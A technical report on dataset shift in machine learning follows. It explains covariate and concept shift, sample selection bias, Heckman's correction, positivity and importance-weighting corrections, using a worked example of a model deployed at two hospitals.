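# Sample selection bias and shift to unseen data: telling them apart and handling each

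## Background: how deployment data can differ from training data

Supervised machine learning uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a function that predicts an outcome from the facts about a case. The standard theory assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the past ones, but often they don't. A hospital buys a model developed on other patients, or a spam filter runs for years while the spam changes. Researchers call this mismatch *dataset shift*. The name comes from the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) recommended it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* as the general term for any difference between the two sources.

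New cases may come from the same regions as the training data but in different proportions, or from regions the training data never covered. What a practitioner can do about the shift depends on which kind it is.

### Features, labels and expected error

The *features* of a case, written $x$, are the facts available when the model makes its prediction, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Statisticians call them covariates. The *label*, $y$, is the outcome to predict, such as whether the patient has a stroke in the next five years.

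The *training distribution*, $p_{tr}$, is the probability distribution that generated the labelled examples. If the examples come from a clinical study, it describes the sort of people who enrolled. The *deployment distribution*, $p_{te}$, generates the cases the model is later used on, in this example the patients who come to a clinic after the study. The subscript stands for "test", because much of the literature calls this the test or target distribution.

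A *loss function* $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores the prediction $f(x)$ against the actual outcome. The simplest one gives 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a mistake. The *expected error* of a model $f$ is its average loss over the deployment distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{te}}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the expected error is the probability of a mistake, so a model that misclassifies 9 of every 100 patients in the long run has an expected error of 9%. Learning theorists call the same quantity the *risk*, which in medical examples can be confused with the patient's risk.

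Fitting a model means reducing its average loss on the training examples, which estimates its expected loss under $p_{tr}$. The developer wants a low expected loss under $p_{te}$, which is the same quantity if the two distributions are equal. When they differ, a model can score very well on held-out examples from the training source and still perform poorly in deployment.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

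Any joint distribution of features and labels splits into two factors:

$$p(x, y) = p(y|x)\,p(x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ gives the frequency of each kind of case, and $p(y|x)$ gives the chance of each outcome for a case with features $x$. Either can change between training and deployment.

*Covariate shift* is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y|x)$ stays the same. In the opening chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but if we ignore passive smoking and confounding factors, as Storkey does, a person with a given habit has the same chance of cancer as before. The right prediction for that person therefore stays the same, but a model's average error can change because the ban alters the share of people for whom its predictions are poor.

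*Concept shift* is a change in $p(y|x)$. If doctors lower the blood-pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension, patients with readings between the new and old thresholds start to receive a different label.

Whether $p(y|x)$ can plausibly stay fixed depends on how the data came about. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems in which the features cause the label. They note that in medical diagnosis the label usually causes the features, because the disease causes the symptoms. When such a disease becomes more common, the chance of each symptom given the disease, $p(x|y)$, stays the same, but by Bayes' rule the chance of disease given the symptoms, $p(y|x)$, generally changes. They call this *prior probability shift*; others call it label shift. Forecasting future illness from age and habits fits covariate shift much better, since a future stroke cannot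 cause a patient's present age.

### Two hospitals

This report uses one invented example throughout. A team develops a model that predicts a future illness from a patient's age and a few other features. Of the training patients, 60% are under 40 and 40% are aged 40 to 64. None are 65 or over because a recruitment rule excluded them, so a larger study under the same rule would have none either. On new patients from the training source, the model is wrong for 5% of those under 40 and 15% of those aged 40 to 64, so its expected error on that population is 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 15% = 9%. Two hospitals now want to use the model.

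| Age band | Share of training patients | Model's error | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 to 64 | 40% | 15% | 80% | 50% |
| 65 and over | 0% | unknown | 0% | 30% |

We also assume that age and the other features are related to the illness in the same way everywhere, and that within each of the two younger age bands, patients at both hospitals are like the training patients in every other respect. Real hospitals differ in many ways at once, but these assumptions leave the age mix as the only thing that varies.

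The proportions at both hospitals differ from those in the training data, but hospital B's data also include a region that the training data never covered. Analysts can try to describe a shift like hospital A's through each patient's selection probability (the chance of entering the training sample) and correct it with importance weights, which count some training examples more than others.

### Support, and where it leaves a gap

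The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability or density. In the example, the support of the training distribution is all the ages that the study admitted, up to 64. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, use a more careful definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood around it, however small, has positive probability. A continuous quantity such as exact age takes any single value with probability zero, so this definition depends on whether patients close to a given age can occur.

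Support concerns combinations of features as well as single ones. For example, a study may include many smokers and many 60-year-olds but exclude 60-year-old smokers.

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, sort shifts by how the two supports relate. Write $S_{tr}$ for the support of the training distribution and $S_{te}$ for that of the deployment distribution. Their four relations look like this in terms of the age bands:

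| Relation | Condition | Example | Unseen region? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $S_{tr} = S_{te}$ | Hospital A | No |
| Training wider | $S_{tr}$ contains $S_{te}$ and more | A clinic that takes only patients aged 40 to 64 | No |
| Deployment wider | $S_{te}$ contains $S_{tr}$ and more | Hospital B | Yes, 65 and over |
| Partial overlap | Each has inputs that the other lacks | A practice for everyone from 40 upwards | Yes, 65 and over |

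An *unseen region* consists of inputs that occur in deployment but lie outside the support of the training distribution. Of the relations listed, only two produce one: the deployment support is wider than the training support, or the two partly overlap. When the supports are equal, each side has every kind of patient the other has, but the distributions can still differ, as hospital A shows. The list omits the extreme case in which the supports do not overlap at all, as with a geriatric ward that admits nobody under 65. The unseen region is then the whole of deployment.

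The same relations occur outside medicine. In one experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the digits 0 to 3. Testing it on 0 to 9 makes the deployment support wider than the training support, and testing it on 2 to 9 makes the two overlap partially. In another experiment, the training digits were all red and the test digits were red, green and blue. They consider such gaps more common now than full coverage and attribute them to biases in data collection, but they give no count to support this.

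Fang and colleagues define the support over pairs of an input and a label, whereas the definition above uses inputs alone. Under covariate shift, this doesn't affect whether there is a gap. Because $p(y|x)$ is the same in training and deployment, a pair that occurs in deployment can be missing from training only if its input is missing. The definitions give different results when a familiar input gets a label it never had before. This is concept shift, and Fang and colleagues regard it as very rare unless the inputs change too. They also ignore differences of probability zero, so a gap counts only if deployment cases have a nonzero probability of falling into it.

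A region can have few or no training examples and still have nonzero probability under the training distribution. If the study had admitted older patients but recruited only three among ten thousand, ages 65 and over would form a *thinly covered region*, meaning inputs with positive but very small training density compared with deployment. A sample may also contain no 58-year-olds by chance, even though the distribution behind it gives them a reasonable probability. The support is a property of the distribution, and a finite sample shows it only roughly, which is why the recruitment rule matters in the example.

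### What "unchanged" means where there are no training data

Calling hospital B's shift a covariate shift is problematic. The definition requires $p(y|x)$ to be the same in training and deployment, but the training distribution has no definite $p(y|x)$ for a 70-year-old. As Chen and Xia explain, probability theory leaves conditional probabilities undetermined on sets of inputs that have probability zero. Illness rates of 10% and 90% at age 70 are equally consistent with the training distribution, because neither changes the probability of anything that distribution can produce. An average of $p_{tr}(y|x)$ over hospital B's patients is therefore arbitrary, and so is any measure of concept shift built on it. *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2016) had noted ten years earlier that nobody can establish that two conditional distributions are identical when they are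 defined over different inputs.

Some fields assume that any input seen in deployment could also have appeared in training. An earlier version of Chen and Xia's paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), notes that this assumption is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference, and support overlap in importance sampling. Chen and Xia propose a new measure of concept shift that stays well defined when the training and deployment supports differ. They pair training inputs with deployment inputs so that the total distance between partners is small, then compare the outcomes of each pair. The pairing uses entropic optimal transport, which adds a penalty that spreads the pairing out.

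It also measures something somewhat different. Suppose age were the only feature. The study has only patients under 65, so a 70-year-old at hospital B could be paired only with someone younger than that. An ordinary rise in illness with age would then register as concept shift, even if the relationship between age and illness had not changed.

For hospital B, then, "covariate shift" has to mean assuming that the same relation between features and illness holds for patients of every age, including those the study turned away. The training data can be used to test a model against that relation up to age 64. Prediction for patients older than 64 is *extrapolation*, which rests on assumptions that cannot be checked with the training data.

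### Names that vary

The literature uses the same terms for different things, "domain shift" most of all. Storkey uses it to mean a change in the system of measurement or description. Some underlying quantity $x_0$ keeps its relation to the outcome, but people observe only $x = g(x_0)$, and the map $g$ changes. His examples include inflation, units of length and lighting. If one hospital records weight in kilograms and another in pounds, patients with a recorded weight of 80 differ greatly between the two, so $p(y|x)$ changes for the recorded number even though the relation between actual weight and outcome stays the same.

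Other papers use the term far more broadly. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) applies it to any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, with covariate shift and "concept drift" as its two classes. In object detection, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) uses it as an umbrella term that also covers changes in scene layout, object size and crowding. The 2016 sparse-filtering paper uses it for training and test inputs that come from different domains, which is close to an unseen region. Papers also label similar changes differently. Storkey treats a camera's move from good light into bad as domain shift, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a vision model trained by day and used at night as an example of covariate shift.

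The term "covariate shift" has also been defined inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that gave two non-equivalent definitions, and another, by Cieslak and Chawla, that defined it as a change in $p(y|x)$, which most authors exclude from covariate shift.

Definitions of "concept shift" differ in how they treat the input distribution $p(x)$. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require $p(x)$ to stay fixed while $p(y|x)$ changes, and so does *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025). This definition leaves no name for a shift in both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such shifts were rare and considered them impossible to solve at the time. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) treats the combination as a real possibility in medicine, one that methods for either shift alone cannot handle.

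From here on, covariate shift means that $p(x)$ differs while $p(y|x)$ stays the same, and concept shift means any change in $p(y|x)$, whether or not $p(x)$ changes. We avoid the term "domain shift". Machine-learning papers often call all test data "unseen", but we use the word only for regions that the training data doesn't cover. For example, a 70-year-old at hospital B comes from an unseen region, while a 50-year-old who arrives at hospital A tomorrow is a new patient from a region already covered.

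## When a shift can be described as sample selection

Hospital A treats the same kinds of patients as the training study, but in different proportions. Such a difference can arise when researchers draw their training cases from the population they care about but keep some kinds of case more often than others. For instance, young people may find it easier to attend a study. Economists and statisticians worked on this problem long before machine learning researchers did, and their models start from a variable that records who was included in the sample.

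### The selection variable

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, described the problem in machine learning terms. Each case drawn from the deployment distribution has features $x$, a label $y$ and a third value $s$, which is 1 if the case enters the training sample and 0 otherwise. The developer sees only the cases with $s=1$. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) likewise defines the deployment distribution as a sum over both values of $s$, so it includes both selected and unselected cases.

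The training distribution is then the distribution of the features among selected cases, $p(x|s=1)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{tr}(x) = p_{te}(x)\,\frac{P(s=1|x)}{P(s=1)}$$

The numerator $P(s=1|x)$ is the probability of selecting a case with features $x$, and the denominator is the average selection probability over the deployment population. Compared with deployment, the training data overrepresents groups whose selection probability is above average and underrepresents those below it.

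For hospital A, dividing each age band's training share by its hospital share gives 0.60/0.20 = 3 for patients under 40 and 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 for those aged 40 to 64. The study's age mix therefore matches a sample from hospital A in which younger patients were six times as likely to be selected. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of them under 40. Recruiting 60% of the younger group and 10% of the older group gives 120 and 80 people, which is the study's 60/40 split. Recruiting 30% and 5% gives the same split with half as many people, so the two distributions determine only the ratio of the selection probabilities.

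The study's researchers may never have visited hospital A, but the shift can still be described as sample selection because their patients have the same distribution as a sample someone could have drawn there in this uneven way.

### What selection can depend on

Applying the same rule to features and labels together, and then dividing by the equation above, gives

$$p_{tr}(y|x) = p_{te}(y|x)\,\frac{P(s=1|x,y)}{P(s=1|x)}$$

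If the label doesn't affect the chance of selection among cases with the same features, the fraction equals 1, and the relation between features and outcomes is the same in training as in deployment. If the label does affect selection among such cases, the training data give the wrong outcome rates even for kinds of patients they cover well.

Zadrozny distinguishes four cases and matches three of them to terms from the statistics of missing data:

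| Selection depends on | Effect on the training data | Missing-data term |
|---|---|---|
| Neither features nor label | None, since the sample is random | Missing completely at random |
| Features only | $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't, which is covariate shift | Missing at random |
| Label only | The mix of labels changes and $p(x \mid y)$ doesn't, which is prior probability shift | None given |
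| Features and label | Both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ can change | Not missing at random |

Selection on features is also called "missing at random", a confusing name because people with different features can have very different chances of being missing. The term means only that people with the same features are equally likely to be missing.

Selection on the label can bias the estimated rate of illness even among patients of the same age with the same recorded features. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such patients will later fall ill. Early symptoms make some of these 100 more willing to volunteer, so the study recruits 20% of them and 10% of the rest. The sample has 20 future cases among 110 people, a rate of 18% instead of the true 10%. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 18%.

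If the study had recorded those early symptoms and they fully explained who volunteered, selection would have depended only on features. Which case applies can therefore depend on what $x$ includes. Zadrozny requires $x$ to include every variable that affects selection. In her example, a model predicts the side effects of a treatment from patients whom doctors chose to treat. Here $x$ must include the facts the doctors used to choose patients, even those with no direct effect on the side effects. Economists usually leave such variables out of $x$ because they want its coefficients to describe what determines the outcome.

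The selected sample alone can't show whether selection depended on the label, because the labels of the people left out are missing. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), a study of biased transaction data used for Japanese labour statistics, treats covariate shift as equivalent to "missing at random". It notes that when data are not missing at random, analysts cannot verify the response probability from the observed variables, so they often have to add assumptions.

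### Two meanings of "sample selection bias"

Authors disagree about whether selection on features alone counts as sample selection bias. Storkey, in his chapter of the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, calls dependence on the label "crucial" to sample selection bias and classifies selection on features alone as covariate shift. In one of his examples, somebody has removed the illegible characters from a collection of handwritten ones. People write some characters less clearly than others, so the cleaning removes more of those.

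Zadrozny uses "sample selection bias" in almost the opposite way. After setting out four cases, she uses the term only for selection that depends on the features alone, which she considers the most important case in practice for classifiers. Storkey's chapter describes her paper as focusing on selection that depends on the label alone, but her text contradicts this.

Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006), use the term more broadly, for any difference between the training and test distributions, with covariate shift as a special case. Their example of breast-cancer screening involves both kinds of selection. Most women who attend are middle-aged, so the sample has the wrong age mix. Most have probably also attended in the previous three years, so the sample contains very few women with the disease because earlier tests had already found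 many of the cases. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) also calls covariate shift a very special case of sample selection bias.

Part of the disagreement is about what "bias" refers to. Storkey is concerned with $p(y|x)$, which selection on features doesn't change, while Zadrozny is concerned with the trained classifier, which can change even when $p(y|x)$ doesn't. She calls a learning method *local* if, with unlimited data, its result depends only on $p(y|x)$, and *global* if it also depends on $p(x)$. By her analysis, logistic regression is local, and naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, is global.

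She tested this on the Adult dataset of census records by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as people over 30. For each training-set size, she drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples and tested the resulting classifiers on the full test set. As the samples grew, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank with logistic regression, but the error from biased training rose with naive Bayes. A support vector machine that tolerates some misclassified training examples improved with more data, but its gap didn't close. Decision trees did very well, which surprised her because the selection affects how they split the data.

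Her result for logistic regression needs a qualification, because her synthetic data came from a logistic curve and so the model had the right shape by construction. When the shape is wrong, the fit depends on where the training cases lie. Storkey shows this by fitting a straight line to curved data. A fit that concentrates on the region of the test data gives a very different line from a fit to all of the data. Selection on features can therefore do harm without changing $p(y|x)$, so it is useful to have a name for it. The terms "selection on features" and "selection on the label" avoid the ambiguity.

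### Heckman's correction for selection on the label

Weighting the age groups differently can't correct the bias in the example of the volunteers with early symptoms, because the illness rate is wrong within each group. Economists often face this problem, since people sort themselves into jobs, unions and training programmes for reasons that also affect their pay. The best-known correction comes from *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; journal version 1979).

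He applies his model to the wages of married women. A survey records a wage only for a woman who works, and in the model she works if the wage she could earn exceeds the value she puts on her time at home. Suppose something the survey doesn't record, such as ambition, raises both a woman's wage and her chance of working. The recorded wages then overstate what women without jobs but with the same recorded features could earn.

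In simplified notation, the model has one equation for the outcome and another for selection:

$$y = x\beta + u, \qquad s=1 \ \text{ if } \ z\gamma + v > 0$$

Here $x$ holds the features that affect the wage, $z$ holds those that affect whether she works, and $u$ and $v$ stand for everything unrecorded. Among the women who work, the average wage is

$$E[y\,|\,x,z,s=1] = x\beta + E[u\,|\,v > -z\gamma]$$

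If $u$ and $v$ are independent, the last term is zero and an ordinary regression on working women estimates $\beta$ correctly. This is selection on features again, provided the features include both $x$ and $z$. If $u$ and $v$ are related, the last term varies between women, and an ordinary regression omits it. Heckman realized that the problem of missing outcomes could then be treated as one missing explanatory variable, which an analyst could estimate and add to the regression.

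To estimate it, he assumes that $u$ and $v$ follow a joint normal distribution. With $v$ scaled to have variance 1, the missing term equals a constant times

$$\lambda(z\gamma) = \frac{\phi(z\gamma)}{\Phi(z\gamma)}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative probability, which here is the chance of selection. Economists call $\lambda$ the inverse Mills ratio. It is about 0.2 for a woman with a 90% chance of working, 0.8 at 50% and 1.8 at 10%. The less likely a woman was to work given her recorded features, the more her unrecorded ones must have favoured it.

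The correction then takes two steps:

1. Fit a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution, to all the women. It predicts who works from $z$ and supplies an estimate of $\lambda$ for each woman who does.
2. Regress the wage on $x$ and the estimated $\lambda$ among the women who work. The coefficient on $\lambda$ absorbs the effect of selection, so the remaining coefficients estimate $\beta$.

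Heckman applied the method to 1,735 women aged 30 to 44 from a 1967 survey, of whom 812 had worked the year before. He found strong evidence that selection distorted estimates of how many hours women work, but little evidence that it distorted estimates of their hourly wage.

The first step requires the features of people who were not selected, whose outcomes are missing. The second assumes that the outcome equation is linear and the errors are normally distributed. It also works much better if some variable in $z$ affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome, a condition economists call an *exclusion restriction*. Without one, $\lambda$ depends on the same variables as the rest of the regression, and because it is nearly linear over much of its range, the regression can hardly separate it from $x\beta$. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*,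 reviewed simulation studies and recommended checking for this collinearity before choosing a method. Where it is severe, an ordinary regression on the selected cases is more robust.

Researchers have often ignored these conditions. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, examined 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used the correction and found potentially valid exclusion restrictions in only four. They also found researchers who had miscalculated $\lambda$ or used the method on yes-or-no outcomes, for which its second step isn't designed. The hospital model also predicts a yes-or-no outcome, so its developers couldn't simply add $\lambda$ to it.

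### Patients with no chance of selection

Heckman's probit model gives everyone a nonzero chance of selection, but patients aged 65 and over had no chance of being selected for the training study. Dividing the training shares by hospital B's shares gives 0.60/0.20 = 3 for patients under 40, 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for those aged 40 to 64, and 0/0.30 = 0 for those aged 65 and over.

This example also has 1,000 patients, now from hospital B, with 200, 500 and 300 in the three age bands. Recruiting 60% of the youngest band, 16% of the middle band and none of the oldest gives 120, 80 and 0 people, which matches the study's age mix. In ordinary language, this is a clear case of sample selection because a recruitment rule excluded people. It also satisfies the equation for $p_{tr}(x)$.

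An analyst cannot recover the hospital's distribution, $p_{te}(x)$, from the sample for the oldest patients. Solving the equation for $p_{te}(x)$ means dividing by the selection probability, which gives zero divided by zero for these patients. The same recruitment would have produced the same 120 and 80 people whether hospital B had 30 patients over 64 or 3,000.

Formal treatments of selection usually exclude this case by assumption. Zadrozny's bias-correction theorem requires $P(s=1|x)$ to be greater than zero for all $x$. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) assumes that every point in the support of the true distribution has a non-zero chance of selection, so the true and sampled distributions have the same support. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) also requires a strictly positive selection probability in its selection model. Hospital B therefore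 falls outside these models, even though biased selection caused its gap.

A chance of selection only slightly above zero satisfies all of these conditions. If ages 65 and over were a thinly covered region, with three patients among ten thousand, their share would be 0.03% in training against 30% at hospital B, so a patient over 64 would be 3,000 times less likely to enter the training sample than one under 40. Hospital B would still count as covered in theory, but those three patients would have to represent 30% of its patients.

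### A deployment population narrower than the training data

The clinic that takes only patients aged 40 to 64 poses the reverse problem. The study's patients couldn't have been selected from the clinic's, because 60% of the study's patients are under 40. Selection can't add kinds of cases that the population lacks. In the equation, $p_{te}(x)$ is zero for patients under 40, so $p_{tr}(x)$ would have to be zero too, whatever the selection probability.

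Yet the clinic's shift is easy to correct. The model is wrong for 15% of training patients aged 40 to 64, and the clinic's patients resemble them, so the model's expected error at the clinic is 15%. To get a model better suited to the clinic, the developers can give the younger patients a weight of zero and retrain on the remaining 40% of training patients.

Whether the training data were drawn from the deployment population is therefore a poor test of whether a shift can be corrected. Hospital B has an unseen region even though its training data were drawn from the deployment population. The clinic has no unseen region, although its training data came from a different population. Covariate shift and "missing at random" also aren't quite equivalent. Selection based on features produces covariate shift in the region the training data cover, but no selection from the clinic's own patients could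 produce the covariate shift seen there.

### Drawing both samples from one pool

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) make the same distinction in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*. They use "sample selection bias" strictly for settings where cases are first drawn from the test distribution and a selection step then determines which ones enter the training set. Their model drops this requirement. It pools the training and test cases, and a variable determines which of the two samples each case belongs to.

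To keep this variable apart from $s$, write $t=1$ for a case in the training sample and $t=0$ for one in the deployment sample. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of the pool, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{tr}(x) = \frac{P(t=1|x)\,p(x)}{P(t=1)}, \qquad p_{te}(x) = \frac{P(t=0|x)\,p(x)}{P(t=0)}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes $p(x)$. Since $P(t=0|x) = 1 - P(t=1|x)$, what remains is

$$\frac{p_{te}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)} = \frac{P(t=1)}{P(t=0)}\left(\frac{1}{P(t=1|x)} - 1\right)$$

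The left-hand side is the importance weight for a training case. In practice, analysts estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart, but with three age bands, counting the patients in each band is enough. Each comparison in the table pools 1,000 training patients with 1,000 patients from one site, so the first fraction on the right-hand side is 1.

| Site | Age band | From training | From the site | Chance of coming from training | Weight |
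|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Under 40 | 600 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clinic | 40 to 64 | 400 | 1,000 | 2/7 | 2.5 |
| Hospital A | Under 40 | 600 | 200 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Hospital A | 40 to 64 | 400 | 800 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Hospital B | Under 40 | 600 | 200 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Hospital B | 40 to 64 | 400 | 500 | 4/9 | 1.25 |
| Hospital B | 65 and over | 0 | 300 | 0 | Undefined |

The clinic is no longer a problem, because the pool includes patients under 40 even though the clinic has none. Each of these patients has a probability of 1 of belonging to the training sample, so their weight is zero. Only the oldest patients at hospital B have no usable weight, because the formula divides by their probability of belonging to the training sample, which is zero.

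All members of the pool must share the same $p(y|x)$, but the pool need not be a real group of people. Tuia, Persello and Bruzzone (2016), in *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data*, describe two satellite images as samples from one underlying distribution, with a bias that depends only on the features. They expect real images to fit this description less well, because light and atmosphere also differ between images. These differences can make the same kind of land look different, which selection from a shared pool would not explain.

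### Positivity as the dividing line

Any two samples can be pooled, so describing a shift as selection doesn't show that it can be corrected. Under covariate shift, hospital A and the clinic differ from hospital B in whether they satisfy *positivity*, the condition that every input that occurs in deployment had a non-zero chance of appearing in training. Bickel and colleagues reach the same condition from the weights, concluding that covariate shift can be compensated for only if the training distribution covers the entire support of the test distribution.

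How the researchers gathered the data still matters, both because a recruitment rule can confirm a gap and because the collection method determines what information an analyst has. Bickel and colleagues point out that the classical selection model needs unlabelled cases that the selection rejected, such as applications a lender turned down but kept, whereas the covariate-shift model needs unlabelled cases from deployment.

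A case sometimes has to pass more than one stage of selection to enter the labelled training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers models that are trained on labels from selected members of one population and then used on another. It assumes that the recorded features account for the selection. For example, a hospital might test only the patients whom its doctors suspect of having a disease, and then sell its model to another hospital. For this shift to be described as sample selection, the buyer's patients must be of a kind that occurs at the first hospital and had some chance of being tested there. If the first hospital never tested anyone under 30, the buyer's 25-year-old patients don't meet the second condition, even if the first hospital has many unlabelled records of 25-year-olds.

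Positivity also doesn't guarantee that the outcome rates carry over. That requires conditional independence, meaning that selection doesn't depend on the label once the features are known. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on a model's error in the target population and splits the gap between this estimate and the true error into three parts: the safety margin that an upper limit should have, the effect of violating conditional independence, and the effect of violating positivity, also called common support. In tests on synthetic data and on records from All of Us, a large American health study, both kinds of violation contributed less to the gap when samples were larger and selection was weaker. Without the violations, the estimate stayed above the true error.

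The violations also contributed less when there were fewer features. This complicates Zadrozny's advice to include every variable that affects selection. Each added variable may help explain who entered the sample, but it also divides the patients into smaller groups, some of which may have had no chance of entering. At hospital A, there is no gap when age is the only feature. If the study had also turned away anyone taking blood thinners, adding medication to the features would reveal one.

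## Correcting a covered shift by reweighting

The training study included every kind of patient that hospital A treats, so the developers can correct for the hospital's age mix without collecting new labels. They give each training patient aged 40 to 64 a weight of more than one and each younger patient a weight of less than one, so that the weighted sample matches the hospital's age proportions. Survey statisticians had long used such weights when Shimodaira (2000) worked out how they affect a model fitted under covariate shift, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

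### The weighting identity

The developers want the model's expected error over the deployment distribution, but their labelled examples come from the training distribution. Write $L(x)$ for the model's average loss on cases with features $x$. This average depends only on the model and on $p(y|x)$, so under covariate shift it is the same in training and deployment. Multiplying and dividing by $p_{tr}(x)$ gives

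$$R(f) = \int p_{te}(x)\,L(x)\,dx = \int p_{tr}(x)\,\frac{p_{te}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)}\,L(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{tr}}\left[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

where $w(x) = p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$ is the importance weight. The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so labelled training examples can estimate it.

The division requires positivity, which fails for hospital B's oldest patients. The identity also requires $p(y|x)$ to stay the same. Under concept shift, $L(x)$ changes, so multiplying the old losses by the density ratio doesn't recover the new ones.

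To train a model for deployment, the developers replace the expectation with an average over their $n$ training examples and choose the model that minimises it:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

When every weight equals 1, this is ordinary training. If the training data are selected from the deployment population, and selection depends only on the features, the weight equals $P(s=1)/P(s=1|x)$. A patient with a quarter of the average chance of selection then counts as four patients.

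### Hospital A's error rate

Suppose the developers test their model on 1,000 new patients from the training source, 600 of them under 40. For Hospital A, the weights are 1/3 and 2, as calculated earlier.

| Age band | Patients | Mistakes | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 600 | 30 | 1/3 | 200 | 10 |
| 40 to 64 | 400 | 60 | 2 | 800 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 90 | | 1,000 | 130 |

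The unweighted error is 9%, but the hospital should expect the weighted error, which is 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 15% = 13%. The weighted error is higher because the hospital has a larger share of the patients on whom the model makes more errors.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies mainly on the 400 older patients. If each patient's loss has the same variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, whereas an unweighted average of $n$ patients has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

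$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{600\times\frac{1}{9} + 400\times 4} = 600$$

The match with the number of patients under 40 is a coincidence. The formula slightly overstates the precision here, because the loss varies more among the older patients, who have the larger weight. The 13% estimate is about as precise as one from 500 patients drawn directly from hospital A.

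### Estimating the weights

The developers can find the weights by counting when there are only two age bands, but with twenty features, most combinations occur once or never. They could estimate the training and deployment densities separately and divide one by the other, but Sugiyama and colleagues warn in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2007) that this tends to work poorly because density estimation is hard. Huang and colleagues add that a small error in a low training density can produce a very large weight. The methods below use the training inputs and a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs, without estimating either density.

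One approach is the classifier already mentioned, which tells the two samples apart:

1. Pool the inputs from both samples and mark where each came from, leaving the outcomes out.
2. Fit a model such as logistic regression that predicts the probability $P(t=1|x)$ that an input came from the training sample.
3. Convert this probability into a weight for each training example, using the formula already derived for pooled samples.

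The probabilities must be accurate as well as correctly ordered. With samples of equal size, a probability of 2% gives a weight of 49, and 1% gives a weight of 99. Most developers estimate the weights first and then train the predictor. Bickel and colleagues note that training them separately generally doesn't produce the best combination of the two models, so they fit both in one optimisation.

*Kernel mean matching*, the method of Huang and colleagues, looks for weights that give the training sample the same average as the deployment sample. Matching the plain averages of the features wouldn't be enough, because two samples can have the same average age and very different age mixes. The method therefore maps each input $x$ to a much longer list of features $\Phi(x)$. For suitable maps, two distributions with the same average of $\Phi$ must be identical. With $m$ training inputs $x_i$ and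 $m'$ deployment inputs $x'_j$, it chooses weights $\beta_i$ to minimise

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta_i\,\Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{j=1}^{m'}\Phi(x'_j)\right\rVert^2$$

Each weight must lie between 0 and a limit $B$, and the weights must average approximately 1. We don't need to compute $\Phi$ explicitly, because the squared distance depends on it only through a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A training case gets a large weight if it resembles many deployment cases and a smaller one if many other training cases lie in the same region. Finding the weights is a quadratic program, a standard problem that existing software solves efficiently.

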